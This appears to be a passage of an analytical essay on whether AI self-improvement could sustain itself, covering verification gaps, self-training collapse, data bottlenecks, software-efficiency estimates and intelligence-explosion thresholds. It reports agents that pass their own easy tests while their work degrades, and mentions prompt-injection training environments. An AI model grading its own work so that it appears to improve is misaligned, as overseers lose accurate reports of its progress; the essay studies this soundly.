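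Several features of Go made this possible. Because its rules are exact, a computer can simulate any line of play perfectly and generate as many games as its chips allow. The rules also determine the winner without error, however strong the players become. The opponent improved along with the program, so games stayed close enough for the result to be informative. Finally, the search could find better moves than the network produced alone. A larger version trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 with search and only 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

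A language model can partly replace the search by making many attempts or reasoning for longer, but the perfect check is much harder to replace.

### Checking has to be easier than producing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity that largely decides whether such a loop can work. They call it the generation-verification gap. When a checker filters a model's answers, it is

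gap = (average score of the answers the checker keeps) − (average score of all the answers)

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones to train on, so two thirds of the training material is right, a gap of about 27 percentage points over the model's original 40%. If the checker accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the kept answers would still be 40% right, and training on more of them would not help.

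Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku takes search, while checking a finished one only takes reading its rows, columns and blocks. But the model still has to be able to check. Song and colleagues gave models 288 small sudokus, and only the largest models, with about 70 billion weights, could improve. One of these, Qwen-2 72B, solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the solutions it accepted were right. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. On trivia questions, even the largest model's accepted answers were less than one percentage point more accurate than its answers overall, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either.

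These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the size at which they began to improve is weak evidence about current ones. With suitable ways of checking, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining compute. The result for trivia seems more likely to hold for newer models, because a model cannot supply a missing fact by reflecting.

Song and colleagues also repeated the loop on school maths problems. The gap nearly vanished after two or three rounds, about as quickly in a model with 72 billion weights as in one with 7 billion. The example above suggests why. The checker accepted the 18 wrong answers in the training material. As the model learns to write answers like those it kept, the checker accepts more and more of its remaining mistakes. Once every answer passes, the gap is zero, even if a third of the answers are still wrong.

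### When the model is its own judge

A developer who has no answer key can let the model vote. It makes several attempts at a problem, and those that reach the most common answer earn the reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. A complete update multiplies the odds of that answer by some factor k, so the new share is

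p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 2, a share of 40% becomes 57%, then 73%, then 84%, and continues toward 100%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Voting makes the model more likely to give the answer it already tended to give, which helps on problems where it was usually right and reinforces its mistakes on the others.

He and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.7 billion weights and about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on the model's majority vote worked as well as training on the correct answers. Then the votes grew more unanimous while accuracy fell. They tried five rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement, with many settings, and nearly all of them eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong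 in only three cases.

Training on up to 128 problems did not cause a collapse, probably because the model adjusted to those few problems without changing much else. Voting is therefore useful for tuning a model to a small set of tasks, but this result gives no reason to expect sustained improvement from it.

Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools) have a similar problem when they write their own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that weaker agents often found a useful strategy and then spoiled it while still passing their own easy tests. Stronger agents were steadier, but could misjudge their progress when real conditions differed from the ones they had tested. The study concludes that reliable improvement needs an acceptance test that the agent cannot write, see or directly optimise.

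Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that, across the field, self-improvement is strongest where a formal proof checker or something similar checks the output, and weakest where the model judges its own output. A proof checker or compiler also stays just as reliable when the model improves, but the model's confidence in itself does not.

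### Gains that reverse and gains that resume

A model's gains can disappear even when the external check is sound. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on competitive programming, using a program to grade each attempt as a pass or a failure. The pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the tasks and grading had not changed. Lin interprets this as the model first sharpening useful habits it already had, then losing much of its general ability to write code as it narrowed its output around brittle patterns that had earned rewards.

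That result came from a single run. Lin also trained models in chains of ten 20-step stages, repeating each chain several times, and again saw performance rise and then fall within a stage. The table shows the average pass rate of the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of the chain.

| Method | Final pass rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a simple and older update rule | 11.8% | – |
| REINFORCE, stopping each stage near its expected peak | 22.2% | 3 |
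| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

With GRPO, the model kept more of its gain from one stage to the next, but it still fell about 17 points from its peak within each stage. There were too few runs to conclude much from the differences among the last three rows.

These were small models trained with basic methods. Khatri and colleagues used a carefully tuned recipe for far longer runs, which levelled off without collapsing, so collapse is not inevitable. But Lin's experiment shows that a self-training loop can destroy its own gains within a few dozen steps, and that somebody or something has to monitor it and keep the best version.

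In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) got a model to improve again after its gains had stopped. A model often can't find the flaw in its own plausible but wrong solution unless it also sees a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan therefore showed one copy of a model the correct solution and had it criticise an attempt, then trained another copy to give the same criticism without seeing the solution. The trained critic could then criticise attempts at new problems that came without a solution.

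Next they took a model with 8 billion weights that ordinary reinforcement learning on hard maths problems could no longer improve, and continued its training with the critic. The model wrote a solution, the critic commented, the model revised it, and a correct final answer was rewarded. The model's first-try success rate, without help from the critic, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems that the original model had solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that it had never solved in 32 attempts. Using the same extra compute for ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

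The critic helped even more when the model could use it during the test. After twenty rounds of revision, the model solved 27.3% of the hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for the model with only ordinary training. In a separate test on science questions that the original 8-billion-parameter model had never solved, a trained critic raised its success rate from 1.5% to 21.0%, while a model thirty times larger scored 8.0% without a critic.

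This matters for the claim that a heavily trained system is close to its limit, because the model had stopped improving partly for lack of good feedback. Better feedback let it improve further without a larger model or new problems. The experiment covers only one round of this training, so a second might not add as much. The method also relied on human-supplied problems with known answers. In one variant, the model criticised itself and no critic saw a correct solution. It did nearly as well at the first try (29.8% against 31.2% on the two groups of problems combined), but its reward still depended on the final answers.

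### Model collapse

Training on unchecked generated data can also cause model collapse, a decline in performance over successive generations as each model trains on more of its predecessors' output.

Suppose a phrase appears in one document in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the phrase will be missing from the training data of the successor and every later model. Rare things are the first to disappear in this way. Errors also accumulate, because each model's errors become part of the next model's training data.

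*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is unavoidable if each generation's output replaces all the real data. Larger samples only postpone it. Collapse can be avoided by keeping some real data, even if it is only 1% of the total. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise describes a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough. In the example, the phrase survives because the original documents stay in the training data.

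Real data can stop errors from growing with each generation, but a little synthetic data may still prevent a model from benefiting as its dataset grows. According to another theoretical result, in *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress in this way. The two results are compatible because a model could stop improving even if its errors don't grow.

Synthetic data has worked better in practice than the second result would suggest. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports large experiments in which one round of training on synthetic data did not necessarily harm a model, and the right kind of synthetic data, mixed with natural text in the right proportion, helped substantially. Textbook-style synthetic data did show signs of collapse. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers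 Weston and Foerster describe synthetic data as a standard building block of leading models. This evidence does not show what happens after ten generations, but developers don't need to discard their real data.

Self-training with a good check also differs from the process in these proofs, because the check adds information that the model's output did not contain, namely which answers are right. Some errors still get through, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes how a model that trains on such solutions learns to repeat the faulty reasoning, and how the damage builds up over several rounds. Its remedy is to check the reasoning automatically before keeping a solution.

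### The argument that data will slow self-improvement

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Nobody can quickly grade a business strategy or a choice of research question, and the outcome may take years to appear. This supports one part of the argument for modest self-improvement, namely that larger gains will need data that arrives slowly.

In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that AI research requires many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running enormous clusters of chips. GovAI is an AI policy institute. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so even a model that learns efficiently from data would lack some of the data it needs.

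Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects delays like these to lengthen takeoff by several years. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need a huge number of examples of experts at work in every field they need to master.

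The industry that builds training environments offers some evidence for this view. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads. Building the tasks takes people who are very good at such attacks. McIntyre says the number available to hire is limited, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. That is still far less than the tens of billions they spend on compute, though some of that compute, perhaps 20% by some guesses, also goes into producing data.

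### The reply that AI can build what it needs

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects the bottleneck to be overcome, because companies have a strong incentive to spend whatever it takes and an AI that can do AI research could build environments for its successors. Such an AI might also find a way to learn from as little data as people need. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in roughly 20 hours. Davidson thinks a system that quickly masters law, games and drug discovery in digital environments has probably acquired a general way of learning, and would need only a little real-world data to confirm that it works elsewhere.

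Models can already write their own tasks where a program can check the results. *SPADE* (2026), which presents a method for models to practise in synthetic environments, describes two earlier systems. In Absolute Zero, one model invents and solves puzzles about short programs, and the answers are checked by running the code. The model gets a higher reward for inventing puzzles that it often fails to solve. R-Zero uses two copies of a model, and rewards one for writing questions that leave the other uncertain. It has no outside check, and it stops improving after a few rounds.

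*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge as well as the model that sets the tasks and the model that solves them. The judge trains partly on comparisons that include answers better than the solver can produce in a single attempt, so that its standards stay above the solver's level. R-Zero and a similar system peaked in the second round and then declined, whereas J-Zero was still improving in the tenth. By then it had gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 points on tasks without them. This is evidence that the early plateaus came partly from judges that did not improve, although ten rounds is a short run compared with AlphaGo Zero's.

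Law is a harder test, because the right answer often depends on details scattered across many documents. In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system at Alibaba that studies a collection of legal documents, sets itself practice tasks, and writes instructions and notes for later use. It then works through training tasks, examines its failures, and keeps a change only if it fixes some of them without causing new ones. The share of new tasks it passed in full rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. The models' weights never changed, and no stronger model helped. But the system received feedback on its training tasks, so it reduced but did not remove the need for outside judgement.

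Whether skill in checkable fields carries over to others is less clear. The most direct test is small. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used a system that searched for computer programs whose output would be useful training data, and trained a model on that output alone. The model's predictions of natural data, which it had never seen, improved steadily as compute increased. At least some of what a model learns from purely artificial data therefore transfers, though predicting data slightly better is far from being able to run a chip factory.

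Reed's argument seems convincing to me for work whose results take months or years to appear. It seems weaker for the many AI experiments that a program can grade within hours or days, because an AI can generate those experiments itself. Scarce data could therefore leave AI systems much better at carrying out research than at directing it, and slow their spread into other work, without stopping them from improving.

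### How fast agents learn from an environment

Good environments also matter after training, because an agent can learn from feedback while it works. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's research group Seed, measures this with 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, games and office work. The agents can run their own tests and submit work to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments. Five leading models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. Averaged over all the tasks, their scores closely followed the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with working time in place of compute and a starting score of zero.

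Suppose the ceiling is 60 points, an agent reaches half of it in two hours, and the curve's steepness, B, is 1. The agent would score 51 at twelve hours and 55 at twenty-four. In practice, curves fitted to the first six and a half hours accurately predicted scores for the rest of the twelve hours.

The curve is smooth only on average. On individual tasks, agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. The curve also plots the best score so far, which can't fall, so it would hide reversals like those in Lin's experiment.

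The study also found that learning speed had roughly doubled every three months among leading models released since September 2025. At that rate, speed would increase sixteenfold in a year, though the record is short. Faster learning does not by itself raise the ceiling, however. In the example, reaching half the ceiling in one hour instead of two would raise the twelve-hour score only from 51 to 55.

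An agent in these tests keeps what it learns only until the run ends, because its weights don't change. For the experience to improve the next model, a developer has to turn it into training data, and that again requires a way to tell which parts were worth learning.

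## How much room for improvement is left in the software

An AI that learns from its own output still follows a training recipe. The argument for modest self-improvement depends on this recipe already being close to the best possible for the available chips and data. Nobody knows what the best possible recipe is, but researchers have measured how fast the best known one has been improving and where the improvements came from. A few have also tried to estimate how much more it could improve.

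### How fast the software has improved

The usual measure of software progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate it.

The simpler way is to choose a level of capability and find models that reached it with less and less compute. If one model needed 10²⁴ operations for a certain test score, and another needed 10²³ for the same score two years later, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. The other way is to fit a formula to many models at once, such as

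capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k sets how much capability rises when compute grows by a given factor, and b increases over the years as software improves.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that software progress in pretraining amounts to a factor of 3 a year. Ho's review, using updated data, gives that estimate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, which is wider than the paper's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale and estimates a factor of about 6 a year by its main method and 20 by another. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Ho's best guess, which covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

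The intervals are so wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and because tests become too easy after a few years. With so little data, one odd comparison can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would imply an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

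The 2024 paper assumed, falsely, that every company had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, as a result, the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. Developers can also tune their models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

One comparison needs fewer assumptions. OpenAI's small 2025 model, gpt-oss-20b, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this corresponds to a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

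Even if efficiency only triples each year, the best recipe will be 81 times more efficient than the best one from four years earlier, which many capable people had already optimised. If the trend continued at Ho's best guess while the supply of chips stayed fixed, software alone would raise efficiency tenfold within a year. But there is good evidence that part of the trend depends on growing supplies of chips and data.

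### Innovations that need scale

In the formula above, better software raises b, which saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that better software might raise k instead, in which case the proportion saved can grow with the size of the run.

Suppose an old kind of network halves its error with every thousandfold increase in compute, a new kind halves it with every hundredfold increase, and the two are equally good at 10¹⁵ operations. At 10¹⁷ operations the new network has halved its error, and the old one would need 10¹⁸ to match it, so the new design saves a factor of 10 in compute. At 10¹⁹ operations it saves a factor of 100, so the saving has grown tenfold even though the design hasn't changed.

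*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found this pattern in the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which began in 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier text directly. The researchers trained small networks of both kinds, with up to 29 million weights. To match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as many, and at a stricter error level it needed 29 times as many. Epoch AI gives figures of 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale of notable models in 2023, implies that transformers have an advantage of about 350 times.

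The other large gain came from correcting how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more text. An influential rule from 2020 put too much into network size, and a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla showed that network size and the amount of text should grow in proportion. The correction makes little difference in small training runs but matters more as they grow, and at the scale of 2023 it reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 3.7.

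The other design changes in the experiments, such as better ways of marking word order or rescaling numbers between layers, each saved less than about a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. In small networks, all the changes together, including the switch to transformers, saved a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate savings would give 21.7.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for an improvement of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, including a published estimate for one further design change. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000 times in a 2024 paper. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction made up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For small training runs, they estimated a total improvement of less than 100 times over the period.

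They also show that software can appear to improve quickly without any new ideas. Suppose a company trains one fixed design, a modern transformer, with more compute every year. Its software appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler transformer, because the modern one is always exactly twice as efficient.

The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 relies on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far less effort on making LSTMs scale well. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else since 2023. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent innovations can't easily explain.

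Still, image recognition offers some independent support. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) compares two measurements of efficiency in that field. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubles every 9 months, while OpenAI, in an older measurement that holds capability fixed, found that it doubles every 16 months. Over four years, these rates give gains of about 40 times and 8 times. Davidson and Houlden suspect that researchers had been finding the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware opened up, which a system with a fixed stock of chips could not do.

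### How much came from data

The word "algorithmic" in many of these estimates is probably misleading too. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of the improvement usually credited to algorithms comes from better training data.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes improved efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate savings would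 give.

The text improved mainly because people got better at selecting it. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a model to predict which pages would help a language model learn.

Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting training text may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They also doubt that efficiency was the main benefit of the newer recipes. Much of the work on models went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down. This made it possible to use more compute, a benefit that tests with small models cannot measure.

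These findings have mixed implications for a system that cannot obtain more data. The stock of data to select from is finite, and each round of filtering leaves less to gain from the next. But an automated researcher could be good at choosing data, because it can train small models on different selections and see which does best. Ryan Greenblatt made this point to Patel and Han, who agree that automated research might speed up this kind of progress a lot. The experiment did not cover data that models generate themselves.

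Distillation, a data technique in which a small model learns from a larger one, inflates the measured rate of software progress. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability for 3% of the compute. Estimates of software progress usually count only the small model's compute, so they show a gain of more than thirty times. But distillation requires a stronger model that already exists, so it reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without, by itself, improving the strongest model.

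### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorted past progress in language models into five kinds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. He has never trained a language model, and he asked readers to correct him.

| Kind of progress | Example | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token | Up to 10 times since 2018, beyond the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction |
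| Handling long texts | Storing earlier text in less memory | Important, but he can't put a number on it |
| Fitting the code to the hardware | Arranging calculations so that chips wait less for data | 20 times over a crude first version, 3 times once the easy gains have gone |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Large, but he can't put a number on it |
| New kinds of training | Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards | Doesn't reduce to a gain in efficiency |

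A tenfold gain between 2018 and 2026 is about 30% a year, far below most published rates. Code has to be refitted to hardware as the hardware changes, so that work never ends. But the gains on any one set of chips are limited, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number in a network cannot take up less than one bit.

In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that improvements were worth a factor of about 4 a year. Byrnes suspects that insiders count some of this work twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and usage drops to 40% because connecting them is difficult. Clever programming then brings it back to 60%. The engineers may record a gain of 1.5 times, but the company just has more chips and uses them as well as before. A system with no new chips would have no such loss to recover.

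As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better-fitted code for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these guesses to see whether his account could produce the right total.

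If these estimates are roughly right, someone who had kept the hardware and text of 2019 would have gained only a factor of 12.5 (5 × 2.5), or about 43% a year. Someone who had kept the hardware but could choose better pages from the web would have gained a factor of 100, or about 93% a year. The result therefore depends heavily on whether "fixed data" means a fixed training set or a fixed pool of text from which to choose one.

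Byrnes relates this history to an old disagreement. One side, which he loosely associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the most efficient way of solving it with the data and hardware they have. The other side expects there to be thousands of person-years' worth of improvements left to make, which would add up to orders of magnitude in efficiency. Byrnes thinks language models are weak evidence for the first side.

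That comes close to supporting the premise of the argument for modest self-improvement, but it concerns only how efficiently people do one thing. Byrnes could not express some kinds of progress as efficiency, and those are the kinds that changed what the models could do. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which an account of pretraining efficiency leaves out. Someone in 2023 could have been right that transformers were efficient at predicting text and still have missed most of what software improvements would add over the next three years.

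### What remains when the hardware is fixed

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use two small formulas to show why the source of past gains matters. Write C for capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

so doubling A always doubles C. At the opposite extreme, algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

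C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing, so an AI that improved the algorithms until A reached 1,000 would need more chips to benefit. The second formula is a deliberately extreme case, but if reality resembles it even partly, past rates of software progress overstate what an AI could do with fixed hardware.

The same paper replies that people may have found algorithms that suit growing computers because their computers were growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction of invention follows inventors' incentives.

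Scale-dependence implies that people have found fewer important ideas than the measured trend suggested, but many could still be left. If an AI discovered another change like the switch to transformers, the largest training runs would already be big enough to benefit from it. The gains might then arrive all at once, whereas the gains from transformers came gradually, as companies bought more chips.

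Ho doubts that such ideas are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already, but he doesn't rule it out. He adds that the limit may not apply to improvements in data. Scale-dependent ideas can also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues note that one may look unremarkable in a small test, or even make a small network worse.

Uneven progress could also put much of the potential gain out of reach. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that depends on two processes whose compute requirements add together. If each takes half the compute, an AI that eliminated the compute needed for one would only double overall efficiency. Further gains would require improving the other. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making code run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. The first kind of work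 often has limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

This evidence makes the premise plausible for one narrow kind of improvement, refining today's code and architecture on today's chips. The case is much weaker for data and new kinds of training.

### How far away the limits might be

Past progress shows only that earlier recipes were far from the best possible. Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain to estimate how much improvement is left.

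Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to do all the work of AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train. A common estimate for a person's lifetime of learning is about 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ a second for about thirty years. If the two end up equally capable, the AI's training is 10,000 times less efficient than the person's learning. Both figures are very uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden allow for a gap of anywhere from 100 to a million times.

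Evolution may have done some of the brain's learning in advance, but the human genome limits how much knowledge it could have passed on. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the genome holds about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, and the brain's learning algorithm has to fit within that. A leading language model's weights take up thousands of times more space. Evolution therefore could not have passed on nearly as much information as a trained model contains, though it could have passed on a very good way of learning.

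Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI has made much progress toward learning from as few examples as people do. He thinks developers have mostly supplied broader and better data instead. If he is right, the gap is as large as ever, so there is a lot of room for improvement, but nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

Davidson and Houlden then ask how much better than the brain a learning system could be, and multiply together guesses about separate improvements.

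| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Clearer and better-chosen material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending what makes some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times |
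| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share their internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

The low ends of these ranges multiply to about 10⁴ and the high ends to about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because it seemed extreme and some items may overlap. Adding the gap between the AI and the brain gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude between the first automated AI researcher and the effective limits of software. They mean this as room to get more capability from the same training compute, which differs from reaching an existing capability with less compute.

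The largest item in the table rests on the Chinchilla result that training is most compute-efficient at about 20 tokens of text per weight. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which correspond roughly to weights, but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data, counting one per second for thirty years. By the Chinchilla standard, the brain is far too big for its data, and a smaller network with more data could do as well with about 30,000 times less compute.

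This calculation is weak evidence. Taken literally, the Chinchilla formula implies that a network with a few hundred million weights, trained on about 10 billion tokens, would match a brain. GPT-2 had more weights than that and learned from about as much text, but it fell far short of a brain. The brain evidently doesn't follow the formula for language models, so its best balance of size and data may be quite different, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. It is still reasonable to think that people would learn more if they could study for a thousand years.

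Critics have objected that the range is too narrow. Davidson and Houlden arrived at many of the figures by asking knowledgeable people to guess, and they don't explain why a fundamentally better learning algorithm should be worth at most a factor of 30 instead of 300 or three million. The known laws of physics hardly constrain the answer. Davidson has accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the published range.

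The estimate could also be too high. Davidson and Houlden note that the best-documented gain in the efficiency of language models at a fixed capability is about 100-fold in three years, and they know of no much larger gain over any period. The cost of a transistor fell further, by roughly eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, but transistors started much further from any physical limit than a system at the level of human experts might be. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, an essay sceptical of explosive takeoff, guessed that software could improve by only one to three orders of magnitude before it needed slow and expensive changes in hardware.

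Even that low guess is a problem for the argument that self-improvement will be modest. If training compute grows three to four times a year, a tenfold improvement in software is worth about two years of that growth, and a thousandfold improvement is worth five or six. At the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, the remaining software improvements are worth ten years or more. For the premise to hold, software could have only a factor of two or three left to improve, and all of these estimates are higher than that.

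Even if there is a lot of room for improvement, how quickly an AI could use it depends on how much the software improves with each doubling of research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings.

### A different approach

The brain is evidence of what some learning system can do, but it doesn't show that a language model could do the same. Transformers pretrained on text and then trained with reinforcement learning may have a limit well below what another method could achieve on the same chips. The first automated AI researcher could be close to that limit even if a different method would allow much more improvement.

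In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, Byrnes defends a scenario that most people in the field had abandoned, in which a small team uses very little compute to train a system that goes from unimpressive to vastly superhuman in a very short time. He expects this to come from a new kind of AI rather than from language models. It would learn more like the brain does and would not get its abilities from huge collections of human data.

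If Byrnes is right, the size of today's training runs would not prevent a leap in AI capabilities. Developers with a method that needed only a small fraction of the available chips could immediately use the rest to train much larger versions or run a huge number of copies.

One objection is that somebody would already have found a much more powerful method if one existed, because it would make so much money. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that had been possible for years. He offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Wheels on suitcases show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but they required no research programme and gave nobody a great advantage. The chain reaction is a closer comparison, though physicists began looking for one soon after they had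 the necessary theory.

Another reply to Byrnes is that a new approach would probably develop much as the present one has. In the discussion of his essay, one critic expected takeoff to last from about six months to a few years, and possibly a decade, even without assuming that language models lead to superhuman AI. This critic thinks compute is likely to remain a main driver of progress under any approach, and that past progress in machine learning is a fair guide to how quickly a new method would improve.

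New methods also have to compete with a mature one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which examines routes from human-level to superhuman AI, observes that researchers may recognise a better approach only after scaling it up. That would take a lot of work and money, using chips and software built for other methods. The transformer was better than its rivals even in small networks, yet most of its advantage appeared only after years of growing training runs.

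None of this rules out a better approach, and the brain remains strong evidence that one exists. The objections bear on how suddenly it would arrive. A method that showed its advantage only in very large runs would be delayed by competition for chips, while one that worked in small experiments would need little compute to test and be hard to keep secret. Byrnes's scenario needs the second kind, which nobody has found yet despite many people looking. An automated AI researcher could search far more widely than they have, so their failure is weaker evidence about what it would find.

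## When a feedback loop of self-improvement sustains itself

How quickly AI researchers could make the remaining improvements in software depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. If the first effect is stronger, progress speeds up without new chips, which would be a software intelligence explosion. If the second is stronger, progress slows down.

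### The threshold

Let I be the total research effort so far and S the efficiency of the software, both equal to 1 at the start. A common assumption is that

S = I^r

Here r, the returns to software research, is the number of times S doubles when I doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort they supply each month is proportional to S. For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are now at work, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

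2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This factor equals 1 when r is 1. Each doubling is quicker than the last when r is above 1 and slower when r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

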